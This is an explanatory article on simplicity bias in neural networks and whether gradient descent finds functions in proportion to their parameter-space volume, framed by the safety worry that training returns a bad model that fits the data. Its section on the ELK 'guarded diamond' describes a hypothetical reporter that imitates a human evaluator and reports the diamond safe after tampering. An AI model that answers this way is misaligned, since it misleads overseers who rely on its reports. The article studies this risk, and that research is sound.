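# Simplicity bias in neural networks and the chance that training finds a bad model that fits the data

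## Why the same training data allow many different models

A neural network is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turns an input such as a photograph into an output such as a label. Training adjusts the parameters until the outputs match a set of examples. In a large network, many different parameter settings match the same examples, and some of them give different outputs on other inputs. Simplicity bias is the tendency of randomly chosen parameters to produce functions with short descriptions far more often than complex ones. Researchers study it mainly as a possible reason why large networks do well on new data. It is also relevant to AI safety, where one concern is that training could return a model that fits every example but behaves badly on other inputs.

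### Parameters and functions

In this field, a network's function is its output for every input, regardless of which parameters produce it. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) defined the parameter-function map, which assigns to each parameter setting the function it computes. Training adjusts the parameters step by step, but the trained network's behavior depends only on the function they compute.

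Many settings of a network's weights give the same function. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the reasons. Swapping two hidden units (those between input and output), along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves every output unchanged. A layer of 512 such units has 512! orderings, a number with more than a thousand digits. Some networks use ReLU units, which pass on a positive sum unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. In these networks, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it also leaves every output unchanged. This redundancy is harmless in itself, since all these settings behave alike.

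Two models count as different here if they compute different functions. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labels on n distinct inputs of d numbers each. They project the inputs onto a line so that they fall at n different positions, and have one hidden unit switch on just before each position. The output weights can then be set one at a time, in order along the line, because each corrects the output at its own point without changing it at earlier points.

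The theorem also applies to a training set of n inputs combined with m further inputs. A network with 2(n + m) + d parameters can match every training label and give the m further inputs any combination of labels. With two possible labels and 100 further inputs, this allows 2^100 (about 10^30) different functions that all fit the training data equally well.

Zhang and colleagues also showed that training can produce a model that fits its training data perfectly but is useless on new data. They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one. A network with about 1.65 million parameters still got 100% of the training labels right. It scored 9.78% on test images, which is chance level, while the same network trained on the true labels scored 85.75%. But training doesn't find every fit that a network can express. *Just How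 Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?* (2024) found that the usual training algorithms can often perfectly fit only training sets with far fewer examples than the network has parameters.

The safety problem concerns different models that fit the same training data. *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas, 2019) reports an experiment that produced both a good and a bad model from the same correct labels. It used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual method of training a network by small steps that reduce the training error. An 18-layer image network fitted all the correct CIFAR-10 training labels from two different sets of starting parameters. It scored 84.8% on test images when the starting parameters were random, but only 56.0% when they came from earlier training on random labels. The experiment shows that bad models that fit all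 the training data exist and that SGD can reach one. Because nobody would start from the second set of parameters by accident, it doesn't show how often this happens from an ordinary start.

Ordinary starting points do lead to different functions. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, on the same examples of whether one sentence follows from another. The copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on familiar kinds of sentences, but between 0.0% and 66.2% on pairs with the subject and object swapped. In one such pair, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor.

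D'Amour, Heller and colleagues named this situation in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training pipeline is underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain, much as a system of equations has many solutions when it has more unknowns than independent equations. In production-grade systems for images, medical scans, language and health records, they changed only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that fixes the random draws in training. Ordinary test scores stayed the same, but stress test results shifted.

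Newer models also vary with the random seed, with some signs that size matters. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) used Pythia, a family of language models with public training runs that differ only in their seed. After further training on facts about invented people, cities and countries, the models had to combine two facts that they had learned separately. Accuracy ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 across seeds at 160 million parameters, and from 0.30 to 0.54 at 410 million. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured the average difference between the next-word predictions of models trained with different seeds. Late in training, predictions became more similar again among the larger models but not among the smaller ones. This is some evidence that scale makes training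 more repeatable, but the measure is an average over ordinary text, and even there predictions converged less for rare words than for common ones. An unsafe model might differ from a safe one only in situations that hardly ever occur in text.

### A unit with two weights

The evidence so far is that models consistent with the same training data differ. Researchers usually measure how likely each one is by its volume, which is the probability that parameters drawn at random from the initialization distribution (which supplies a network's starting values) produce a given function or set of functions.

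The smallest useful example is a single unit with two weights, w1 and w2, drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. For an input (x1, x2), it outputs 1 when w1x1 + w2x2 is above 0, and 0 otherwise. The output for (1,0) therefore depends on the sign of w1, the output for (0,1) on the sign of w2, and the output for (1,1) on the sign of w1 + w2. The outputs for these three inputs, written in that order, form a label pattern, so 101 means 1 for (1,0), 0 for (0,1) and 1 for (1,1).

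| Label pattern | Weights that produce it | Volume |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | both positive | 1/4 |
| 000 | both negative | 1/4 |
| 101 | w1 positive, w2 negative, sum positive | 1/8 |
| 100 | w1 positive, w2 negative, sum negative | 1/8 |
| 011 | w1 negative, w2 positive, sum positive | 1/8 |
| 010 | w1 negative, w2 positive, sum negative | 1/8 |
| 001 | none: two negative weights cannot have a positive sum | 0 |
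| 110 | none: two positive weights cannot have a negative sum | 0 |

Plotting each pair of weights as a point in the plane shows where the numbers come from. Multiplying both weights by the same positive number leaves every output unchanged, so only the point's direction from the origin affects the outputs, and the normal distribution makes all directions equally likely. The points that produce a given label pattern form a wedge, and the pattern's volume is the wedge's angle divided by 360 degrees. The wedge for 111 spans 90 degrees and the wedge for 101 spans 45.

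The table agrees with a general theorem that Mingard, Skalse and colleagues proved in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019). For a unit of this kind with n weights, given all 2^n inputs made of zeros and ones, the number of inputs with output 1 is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 2^n − 1. With two weights, the fourth input, (0,0), always gives 0, so the number is 0, 1, 2 or 3, each with probability 1/4. In the table, 000 has probability 1/4, 100 and 010 have 1/4 together, 101 and 011 have 1/4 together, and 111 has 1/4. Individual patterns have unequal probabilities because some share their 1/4 with another pattern.

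Now train the unit on one example: "(1,1) gives 1". Three of the patterns in the table fit it and have some volume, namely 111, 101 and 011. Their volumes add up to 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/2. Dividing each by that total gives the posterior over functions, the volumes of the consistent functions rescaled to sum to one:

- 111 has posterior 1/2.
- 101 and 011 have 1/4 each.
- 001 has 0.

Treating the four label patterns that end in 1 as equally likely would give each a probability of 1/4, including 001, which no choice of weights can produce. For 111, 1/4 is only half the correct probability.

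Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, write the same calculation for networks of any size. If P(f) is the volume of a function f, S the training data, and P(S) the total volume of all functions that fit S, then

P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S) for every f that fits S, and 0 for every other f.

The formula describes guess-and-check, a real but impractical training method that draws parameters at random until the network fits the data. In the example, half of all draws fit, so it takes two draws on average. Mingard and colleagues compare functions only on a finite list of inputs for practical reasons, and the two-weight unit shows why a restriction like this is needed. If we compare functions at every point of the plane, each direction of the weights gives a different function, and each function has volume zero. Comparing them on only three inputs divides these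 infinitely many functions into six groups whose volumes we can compute.

Engineers train networks with SGD rather than guess-and-check, so Mingard and colleagues define a second probability, the chance that an optimizer started from random parameters ends at f. The volume hypothesis is the claim that this probability roughly matches the posterior, meaning that among models with low training error, SGD finds each kind roughly in proportion to its volume. The posterior describes the results of SGD, and not just those of guess-and-check, only if this hypothesis holds.

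### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research organisation, describes a case where it matters a great deal which pattern results from training, unlike in the two-weight example. An AI system operates the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond. The system's core is a predictor that takes the camera's view so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People judge which predicted videos look good, a model learns to imitate their judgments, and a search picks the actions whose predicted video looks best.

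Some sequences of actions would replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. The predicted video would look perfect, so the search could well choose these actions. But to predict the video correctly, the predictor must have represented the tampering somewhere in its computation. Christiano and colleagues want to extract that information with a reporter, an extra part that shares the predictor's computation and learns to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

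People can give correct answers only when they can tell what happened, so the training data come from easy scenes, such as those where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. Two quite different reporters fit these data.

The truthful reporter, which Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator, translates the predictor's knowledge into answers. Suppose the predictor represents the world as a list of positions in space with the material at each, while a person thinks in terms of "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack". The truthful reporter looks up the positions that hold the diamond and converts them into the person's terms.

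The human simulator uses almost none of this. It takes the first part of the video, the actions and the predicted second part, and works out what a human who saw them would believe. In an easy scene the human would be right, so the simulator gives the same answer as the truthful reporter. If the scene has been tampered with in a way too clever for a human to notice, the truthful reporter answers "no" to the question about the pedestal and the human simulator answers "yes".

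The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, about a later contest for solutions, illustrates the difference with two possible worlds. In one, the diamond is safe. In the other, a thief has taken it, and a hacked camera shows the same picture as in the first. The human simulator works from the observations, so it has to give the same answer in both worlds, but the truthful reporter can give different answers because the predictor's internal state differs.

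"Truthful" here means faithful to the predictor, which can itself be wrong. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formally distinguishes truthful answers, which match the world, from honest ones, which give the value that is most probable under the system's own model of the world. The truthful reporter in the diamond case is honest in this sense. The paper also renames the human simulator the evaluation simulator, since the judge in training might be another program.

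The truthful reporter and the human simulator both fit the training data only if the training answers are correct. If the human labellers make mistakes, the simulator can copy them and the truthful reporter cannot, so training favours the simulator. Friedl and colleagues prove that when the evaluator's mistakes in training follow a learnable pattern, every system that performs optimally is the evaluation simulator. The truthful reporter then does not fit the data, so its posterior probability is zero, however large its volume. The discussion of volume in the diamond case therefore assumes labels without such errors.

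With correct labels both reporters fit, and the formula for the posterior has a simple consequence. Each reporter's probability is its volume divided by the same P(S), so the odds between them are

P(simulator | S) / P(truthful | S) = P(simulator) / P(truthful),

where each volume is that of the whole set of functions that behave in the given way. The training data have dropped out. More easy scenes would eliminate other reporters and leave these odds exactly where they were. What decides between the two, if guess-and-check is a fair guide to training, is their relative volume, and that probably depends on which of them is simpler, a disputed matter.

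### Two ways to judge a training method

Christiano and colleagues say it is "not obvious which one gradient descent would find", and they do not try to estimate the odds. They consider the mere possibility of the human simulator enough reason to revise the method. They apply the same standard to the predictor, so the method must not fail if the predictor works in some particular way, "regardless of how likely that is". This is worst-case quantification, which requires a training method to be safe for every model it might return that fits the data, however unlikely. They adopt it because they worry that methods that work on today's systems may fail suddenly on more capable ones.

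The alternative standard accepts a training method if it is unlikely to produce a bad model. To apply it, we set a limit on the acceptable risk, add up the probabilities that training returns each bad model that fits the data, and compare the total with that limit.

Suppose the two-weight unit is again trained on "(1,1) gives 1", and that an output of 0 on the input (1,0) would be dangerous. The pattern 011 fits the data and is dangerous, so the method fails the worst-case demand. Guess-and-check returns 011 with probability 1/4, which few people would accept either. A second training example, "(0,1) gives 1", raises that probability to 1/3, because it eliminates the safe pattern 101 and leaves 111 and 011 with their old odds of two to one. Only a training example on (1,0) would eliminate 011.

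The standards lead to different conclusions if the training example stays the same but the dangerous output is now 0 on the input (100,99). Bad units that fit the data still exist. With weights −1 and 1.005, for example, the sum on (1,1) is 0.005, which gives the correct output 1, and the sum on (100,99) is −0.505, which gives 0. The method therefore still fails the worst-case demand. But the bad weights fill a wedge of only 0.29 degrees out of the 180 degrees that fit the data, so guess-and-check returns a bad unit only about once in 625 successful draws. Whether that is good enough depends on how harmful a failure would be and how many times one trains.

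The pattern 001, by contrast, is not a problem under either standard, because no weights produce it and so training cannot return it. A worst-case argument has to consider only the functions that the network can compute, rather than every conceivable set of labels.

In the diamond example, training on easy scenes fails in the worst case because a human simulator also fits those scenes. Nobody knows how likely this failure is. Estimating that would require the volumes of the simulator and the honest system, and a reason to think that SGD's results follow those volumes. Friedl and colleagues prove the worst-case result as a theorem. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in situations outside it. Then a training strategy that is indifferent between systems that perform optimally in training *may* return the evaluation simulator, so no such strategy is certain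 to produce an honest system. A bias towards large volumes is a departure from indifference, but guess-and-check can still return the simulator as long as it has any volume at all. The theorem gives no probability for this outcome, and certainty is lost whether a method returns the simulator in half of its runs or in one run in a billion.

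## The case that simple functions fill most of parameter space

In the two-weight unit, the largest volume was only twice the smallest nonzero volume. In larger networks, volumes differ by many orders of magnitude, and the functions with large volumes tend to have short descriptions. Support for this comes from a general theorem about short descriptions and from experiments that count the functions random networks compute. This evidence concerns networks before training and doesn't establish whether SGD also favors functions with larger volumes.

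### Description length

A network with 7 inputs and one output, each 0 or 1, computes a Boolean function. The inputs have 2^7 = 128 possible combinations, so listing the output for each in a fixed order gives a 128-bit string that fully specifies the function. Some of these strings have much shorter descriptions, such as "128 zeros" or "01 repeated 64 times", but a string made by tossing a coin 128 times almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself.

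The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints it. Switching programming languages changes this length by at most a constant, because a translator of fixed length lets a program written for one language run in another. No algorithm can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string, because none can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever finish.

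Researchers therefore use computable stand-ins, mostly borrowed from data compression. Valle Pérez and colleagues mainly use a version of Lempel-Ziv complexity, which comes from a 1976 compression method. The method reads a string from left to right and cuts it into pieces, ending each piece as soon as it differs from everything that came earlier. The complexity is the average number of pieces from a forward and a backward reading, multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the string's length. For a 128-bit string, that logarithm is 7. The alternating string 0101... has three pieces (0, then 1, then a long repeat of what came before), so its complexity is 21. A constant string has complexity 7 by definition.

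Valle Pérez and colleagues also tried other measures of complexity, including the size of a Boolean formula for the function and the share of inputs where changing one bit changes the output. These all correlated with one another and with volume, but differed in which regularities they could detect. Any such stand-in for the length of the shortest program can fail badly on some strings. For example, a short program can print the digits of π, but compression methods find no pattern in them.

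### Why a large volume implies a short description

Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derived an upper bound on probability for a wide class of maps, including the one from RNA sequences to the shapes they fold into. Valle Pérez and colleagues applied it to the parameter-function map. The argument treats parameters as numbers with finitely many digits, as they are in a computer, and has four steps:

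1. A program can go through every parameter setting, work out which function each one gives, and so list all the functions with their volumes.
2. A standard coding method then assigns each function a code word, with shorter words for larger volumes. A function of volume P gets a word of about 1 − log2 P bits, so a volume of 1/1024 gives an 11-bit word.
3. The listing program and the code word together specify the function. The shortest description cannot be longer than this one, so the Kolmogorov complexity of f is at most −log2 P(f) plus a constant. The constant includes the length of the listing program, which has to contain a description of the architecture.
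4. Rearranging gives P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + constant), where K(f) is the Kolmogorov complexity.

If the shortest description of a function takes 100 bits more than the constant, its volume is therefore at most 2^−100, or about 10^−30.

For practical use, Dingle and colleagues replace the true complexity with an estimate K, such as the Lempel-Ziv measure, and write the bound as

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK + b),

where a and b depend on the map but not on the function. This replacement is an assumption that experiments have to justify. To estimate a, they use the fact that the bound should fall to about the average volume, 1/N for N functions, at the highest complexity. With b near zero, a is then log2 N divided by the highest complexity, and it usually lies within a factor of ten of 1.

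The map has to meet five conditions:

- Its own description must be much shorter than that of a typical output. The information needed to describe a standard network grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs n, while a typical Boolean function takes 2^n bits.
- There must be many more parameter settings than functions, so that volumes can differ.
- The number of functions must be large.
- The map must be nonlinear, because a linear map gives no output more than its share.
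- It must not mainly produce strings like the digits of π, which the complexity estimate would misjudge. Valle Pérez and colleagues consider this the least understood condition. Their evidence for it is that they found no function with both a large volume and a high Lempel-Ziv complexity.

An experiment by Dingle and colleagues shows why the first condition matters. They used a 32-by-32 matrix of random numbers as a map. More than half of the inputs mapped to fewer than 0.1% of the outputs, but these favoured outputs were not especially simple. A random matrix has a long description, so the constant in step 3 is large and the bound rules out very little. When they used a matrix with a short description instead, the favoured outputs were simple.

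Even when all five conditions hold, the bound doesn't prove that a network has any bias. A map that gave all 2^128 Boolean functions the same volume would also satisfy it. The bound implies only that any function with an unusually large volume must be simple. The proof also covers only the true Kolmogorov complexity, and only when that complexity is large. For a string of 128 bits, the constant could be as large as the complexity. As Mingard and colleagues noted in their 2019 paper on Boolean functions, theory does not yet fully explain why the bound works so well on small systems.

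### Ten billion random networks

Valle Pérez and colleagues tested the prediction on a network with 7 inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units each, and one output. This network can express almost all of the 2^128 (about 3.4 × 10^38) Boolean functions of 7 inputs. They drew its parameters at random 10^10 times and counted how often each function appeared.

Many functions appeared again and again among these ten billion networks, though the chance of even two networks computing the same function would be below one in 10^18 if all functions were equally likely. The functions' frequencies covered as wide a range as a sample of that size can show. Ranked from highest to lowest, the frequencies closely followed Zipf's law, with no constants adjusted to fit the data. Under this law, the function at rank r has a volume of 1/(r ln N), with N = 2^128, so the most common function has a volume of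 about 1.1% and the second most common has half that.

The paper's best-known figure, that volumes range over 39 orders of magnitude, comes from extending this formula to the last function. A sample of ten billion draws cannot measure volumes much below 10^−10, so it covers only about eight of those 39 orders of magnitude.

In a sample of 10^8 parameter draws, every function that filled a large volume of parameter space had a low Lempel-Ziv complexity, as the bound requires. The choice of parameter distribution had little effect on these volumes. Adding up to two hidden layers made complex functions more common, probably because the network could then express more of them. With five or eight hidden layers, simple functions became more common again.

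For a more realistic case, they drew 250 random settings of a four-layer convolutional network, a type designed for images, and recorded how each one labelled 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. Counting repeats is impractical at that size, so they estimated the volume of each labelling with a Gaussian process, a formula that is exact only for infinitely wide networks. Simpler labellings again had larger estimated volumes, but this evidence is less direct than a count.

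### A proof for networks with one unit

For a perceptron, a network with a single unit like the two-weight example, we don't need sampling. Mingard and colleagues proved in 2019 that all 2^n possible numbers of 1s are equally likely. In their proof, they draw the sizes of the weights first and then the signs, with all 2^n combinations of signs equally likely. For any fixed sizes, each combination gives a different number of 1s, so each number occurs for exactly one combination and has probability 2^−n.

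We can check this on the two-weight unit with weights of sizes 2 and 1:

| Weights | Outputs for (1,0), (0,1), (1,1) | Number of 1s |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 111 | 3 |
| 2 and −1 | 101 | 2 |
| −2 and 1 | 010 | 1 |
| −2 and −1 | 000 | 0 |

If the first weight is the smaller one, the two middle patterns become 011 and 100, and each number still occurs once. The two weights are equally likely to be the smaller one, so each of the four middle patterns has volume 1/8, matching the volumes calculated from angles.

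The bias arises because each number of 1s has the same total volume, 2^−n, but some numbers of 1s belong to many more functions than others. Only one function has no 1s, so its volume is the full 2^−n. A perceptron can produce n functions with exactly one 1, so their average volume is 2^−n divided by n. With two weights, these volumes are 1/4 and 1/8, as in the example. Many more functions have a middling number of 1s, so their volumes are smaller on average. With 7 weights, the function that always gives 0 has volume 1/128, compared with 2^−128 if all Boolean functions were equally likely.

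A function that nearly always gives the same output has a short formula, since the formula only needs to list the exceptions. The theorem therefore proves a crude bias towards simplicity. The alternating string 0101... is also very simple, but half of its entries are 1s, so the theorem doesn't show that it is more likely than any other balanced string. In samples from perceptrons with 7 weights, Mingard and colleagues found a further preference for simple functions among those with the same number of 1s. This preference was weaker for uniformly distributed weights than for normally distributed ones, whereas the theorem holds for both. They also proved that, in the limit of infinitely wide layers, adding ReLU layers strengthens the preference for lopsided outputs.

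To explain why networks learn to sort photographs into equally common classes, the bias has to favour simple functions among balanced ones, not just lopsided functions over balanced ones. Valle Pérez and colleagues tested this by training small networks on Boolean functions that output 0 and 1 equally often. Test error still varied a good deal, and was lower for functions with lower Lempel-Ziv complexity.

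### Weakening the bias

These results show that random networks favour simple functions and that networks do well on simple tasks, but some other property of networks might explain why they do well. Testing this requires changing the bias towards simple functions and seeing whether test error changes with it. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) found a way to do this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*.

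They used tanh units, whose output follows an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. When the random starting weights of a deep tanh network are large enough, the network enters a chaotic regime, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer until similar inputs give unrelated outputs. Random networks in this regime produce simple functions less often, so the standard deviation of the weights, σ, controls the strength of the bias. The method wouldn't work with ReLU units, because changing σ hardly affects their bias.

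The test network had 7 binary inputs and 10 layers of 40 tanh units. Mingard and colleagues chose a target function, trained the network on 64 of the 128 possible inputs until it made no errors, and tested it on the other 64. They repeated this from 1,000 random starting points. With σ = 1 the volumes resemble those of a ReLU network, and with σ = 8 the bias toward simple functions is much weaker.

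On simple targets, the network with σ = 8 made far more test errors than the network with σ = 1. It typically learned functions more complex than the target, while the σ = 1 network most often learned functions simpler than the target. The difference shrank as the targets became more complex, and both networks did badly on very complex targets. Choosing at random among the 2^64 functions that fit the training data does no better than chance on any target.

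In a further test, they discarded every learned function above a chosen complexity limit. Raising the limit beyond the target's complexity steadily increased the random chooser's errors, because it could pick from many more wrong functions. The limit made little difference to the network with σ = 1, which was already biased against complex functions.

Mingard and colleagues estimate that at σ = 8 the simplest functions still have about 10^25 times the average volume. This bias fails because the number of functions grows so quickly with complexity (about 2^K functions have complexity K). If each of them has a volume proportional to 2^−K, the two factors cancel, and every level of complexity has roughly the same total volume. The network with σ = 1 comes close to this. If volumes fall more slowly, complex functions fill most of the space because there are so many more of them.

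A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the target has a complexity of 20 bits, complexities run up to 128, and a complex function matches each training label with probability 1/2. If a function's volume is proportional to 2^−K, where K is its complexity, the 128 complexity levels share the total volume equally and the target has a volume of about 2^−27. After 27 training examples, the complex functions that still fit by luck have about the same total volume as the target. Each further example halves their total and leaves the target's volume unchanged. If volumes fall only as 2^(−K/2), the target's volume is about 2^−75, and the two volumes become equal only after about 75 examples, which is more than the 64 in the experiment.

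Mingard and colleagues found the same pattern with images when they trained tanh networks with 200-unit layers on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST or 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. Test error increased with σ and with the number of layers, both of which push the network further into the chaotic regime. Giving a quarter or half of the digits wrong labels, which makes the target more complex, narrowed the gap between networks with strong and weak simplicity bias.

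This is the best evidence that the bias in random parameters causes good test results, because the researchers changed the bias and the test results changed with it. But σ also sets where SGD starts, which could affect test error in other ways. For the Boolean tasks, Mingard and colleagues partly answered this objection by predicting the complexity of the learned functions fairly well from volumes alone. The image networks were too large for that calculation.

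### Activation functions, and tasks where simplicity hurts

The tanh result and the stability of ReLU networks suggest that much of the bias comes from the activation function, which turns a unit's summed input into its output. Damien Teney and co-authors also found in 2024 that ReLU units are critical to the bias in typical architectures. In a 2025 follow-up, *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues looked for tasks where a different activation function would do better.

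They let the activation function take almost any shape by building it from straight lines between about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trained a network with a fixed activation function, and an outer loop adjusted the function to reduce the error on held-out data. To measure a trained network's complexity, they moved in a straight line from one training input to another and added up how much the output rose and fell along the way.

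The search brought almost no improvement in image classification. When it started from a ReLU, it ended near GeLU, a widely used smooth variant. But when the same networks had to predict a digit's value as a number instead of choosing among ten classes, the new activation functions were clearly better, and the networks that used them computed more complex functions.

On 16 tabular data sets, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, which classify by a series of yes-or-no questions. Learned activation functions closed this gap. Tables often contain entries such as the day of the week, where a small change in the input can abruptly change the right answer. A bias toward simple, smooth functions makes these abrupt changes harder to fit. But low complexity was still best on some of the tables, and ReLU networks did quite well on those.

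Teney and colleagues also report gains in cases of shortcut learning, where a network relies on an easy feature that happens to predict the training labels instead of the intended one. Different activation functions led networks to use different image features. This is an important qualification for safety, because a strong bias towards simplicity reduces the risk of a bad model only if the good model is simpler, and increases that risk if the bad model is simpler.

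The study does not completely isolate the effect of simplicity. On a dataset of photographed house numbers, networks with ReLUs and networks with learned activation functions had different accuracies at the same measured complexity, so the search must have changed something about the networks besides their complexity.

### Applying the result to particular functions

The bound is only an upper bound, so a simple function can still have a tiny volume. For example, XOR (pattern 110) outputs 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1, and AND (pattern 001) outputs 1 only when both are. Few functions have shorter descriptions, but XOR and AND both have volume zero in the two-weight unit.

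Functions far below the bound can't together fill much of parameter space. According to *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*, outputs further below the bound come from simpler inputs, which here means simpler parameter settings. Most settings are complex, so these functions can take up only a limited volume in total. A randomly drawn network will therefore usually compute a function near the bound. This is reassuring about typical draws, but it doesn't help much with a function chosen for some other reason, such as being the truthful reporter. Dingle and colleagues warn that a function picked uniformly at random from all functions, rather than by drawing parameters, is unlikely to lie close to the bound.

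The constants also matter when we compare two particular functions. A change of programming language, or of architecture, can add a fixed number of bits to one description and not to the other. Those bits are negligible for the very long descriptions that the theorem concerns, but with a = 1 a difference of 20 bits changes the odds between two functions by a factor of about a million. A reporter with a short description in English may not be simple for the network in question, so we need to know how complex two reporters are for that network before we can say that one is simpler and therefore has the larger volume.

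Any single complex function takes up a negligible volume of parameter space, but a large class of them may not. In the network with σ = 1, the functions at each level of complexity had roughly the same total volume. The very simplest functions therefore fill vastly more of parameter space than their number would suggest, but not most of it. If a model could be dangerous in a great many complex ways, the combined volume of the dangerous functions might still be considerable, and the training data would have to rule them out.

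Researchers have counted functions directly only in tiny networks. In the journal's published *Peer Review File*, a referee of the 2025 paper called its Boolean setting "extremely unrealistic". Mingard and colleagues replied that their network can express all 2^128 functions and can easily be made to overfit, so it poses the same puzzle as a large one. They added that calculations for infinitely wide networks gave very similar results. This is a good answer to the complaint about width, but it is less convincing about the inputs, because 7 binary inputs allow only 128 cases, while a single CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers.

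There is less evidence for transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer's code is very short compared with a table of its outputs for every possible text, so the upper bound should apply to it. But the bound cannot show how unequal the volumes are, and the counts and image experiments described here all used fully connected or convolutional networks. In 2022, Satwik Bhattamishra and co-authors argued that transformers have a simplicity bias and studied how these networks learn Boolean functions that depend on only a few inputs. Mingard and colleagues cite this work and think that the bias may play an important role in models such as GPT-4, but that much of these models' recent progress probably comes from further biases that the optimizer adds.

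## The case that gradient descent finds functions in proportion to their volume

Random draws of parameters favor simple functions, but SGD draws parameters at random only once, for its starting point. Every later step follows the slope of the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the training labels. So unless the volume hypothesis holds, SGD could often end at functions of tiny volume and hardly ever at functions of large volume.

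Gradient descent on the two-weight unit can find functions in proportions that differ from their volumes. Suppose we train the unit on "(1,1) gives 1" in very small steps and stop as soon as the output is correct. Half of all starting points already give the correct output, so training leaves them unchanged. From the other half, every step adds the same amount to both weights, because the output for (1,1) depends only on their sum. When the sum gets just above zero, one weight is positive and the other negative, so all these runs end at 101 or 011. If we keep training, with a loss that keeps falling as the sum grows, both weights eventually become positive and nearly every run ends at 111.

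| Label pattern | Guess-and-check | Gradient descent, stopped at the first correct output | Gradient descent, continued for a long time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 1/2 | 1/4 | close to 1 |
| 101 | 1/4 | 3/8 | close to 0 |
| 011 | 1/4 | 3/8 | close to 0 |

The pattern 011, which is the bad one if an output of 0 on (1,0) is dangerous, therefore has probability 1/4, 3/8 or close to 0 depending on how we train. The volumes in this unit are so similar that the path the weights take easily outweighs the differences between them. The case for the volume hypothesis is that volumes differ far more in a large network, by enough to outweigh the effect of the path.

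### Counting where SGD ends

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard and colleagues tested this by estimating both probabilities for the same functions. Their main experiment had four steps:

1. They fixed a training set of 10,000 MNIST digits and a test set of 100, sorted only into even and odd. They defined a function by its labels on the 100 test images, which gives 2^100 (about 10^30) functions that fit the training data.
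2. They drew starting parameters at random, trained the network until its first full pass through the data without a training error, and recorded its function. They did this a million times (between 10^4 and 10^6 times in most other experiments) and counted how often each function appeared.
3. They estimated the posterior of each function with a Gaussian process.
4. They plotted the two probabilities against each other.

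The third step relies on the fact that as the layers of a random network get wider, its outputs on any fixed list of inputs approach a joint normal distribution, with correlations determined by the architecture. Once the outputs on the training images are fixed, the outputs on the test images also follow a normal distribution. Mingard and colleagues drew a million samples from this distribution, turned positive outputs into 1 and the rest into 0, and counted the resulting functions. This amounts to guess-and-check for an infinitely wide network, but it doesn't require finding a random network that happens to fit 10,000 digits, which would almost never occur.

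The test set has to be small, because doubling its size roughly squares the number of runs needed. Two networks that agree on the 100 images count as the same function, however much they differ on other images. If the test set contained only easy scenes from the SmartVault, the truthful reporter and the human simulator would count as one function, and the experiment would not show how often SGD finds each.

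### How closely the two probabilities agree

The main experiment trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units, using plain SGD and mean squared error loss. For functions that came up often, the probabilities under SGD and under the Gaussian process typically agreed within a factor of ten. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the SGD runs and 90% of the Gaussian process draws. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process.

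A factor of ten is close agreement on this scale, since the average function has a posterior of about 10^−30. More than half of the functions that fit the training data get between 47 and 53 of the test images wrong, and only about one in 10^25 gets three or fewer wrong. SGD and the Gaussian process both favor this tiny group, which alone is weak evidence for the volume hypothesis because any two good learning methods would do so. They also favor the same functions within the group, with similar frequencies, which is much stronger evidence.

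But the comparison covers only the most probable functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the posterior probabilities of functions that fit the data vary over hundreds of orders of magnitude, but a million runs cannot reliably measure a probability much below one in 100,000. For functions with many test errors, they could only conjecture that SGD's probabilities fall as steeply as the posterior.

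The agreement is also weaker among rare functions. About 2.3% of the SGD runs ended at functions that never came up in a million draws from the Gaussian process, while only 0.04% of the draws gave functions that SGD never reached. The 2.3% is far more than the combined posterior probability of those functions, although some of the gap may come from errors in the Gaussian process. The discrepancy hardly affects the average test error, but it matters for safety if the dangerous models are among those with small volumes.

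Other networks and data gave similar results, with some looser matches. For a convolutional network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, the probability that the optimizer found a function correlated strongly with that function's posterior probability. Adding max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch of an image, raised the probability of the most accurate function under both the optimizer and the posterior. With squared-error loss, this network's SGD runs and its Gaussian process gave the same single function more than 99% of the time.

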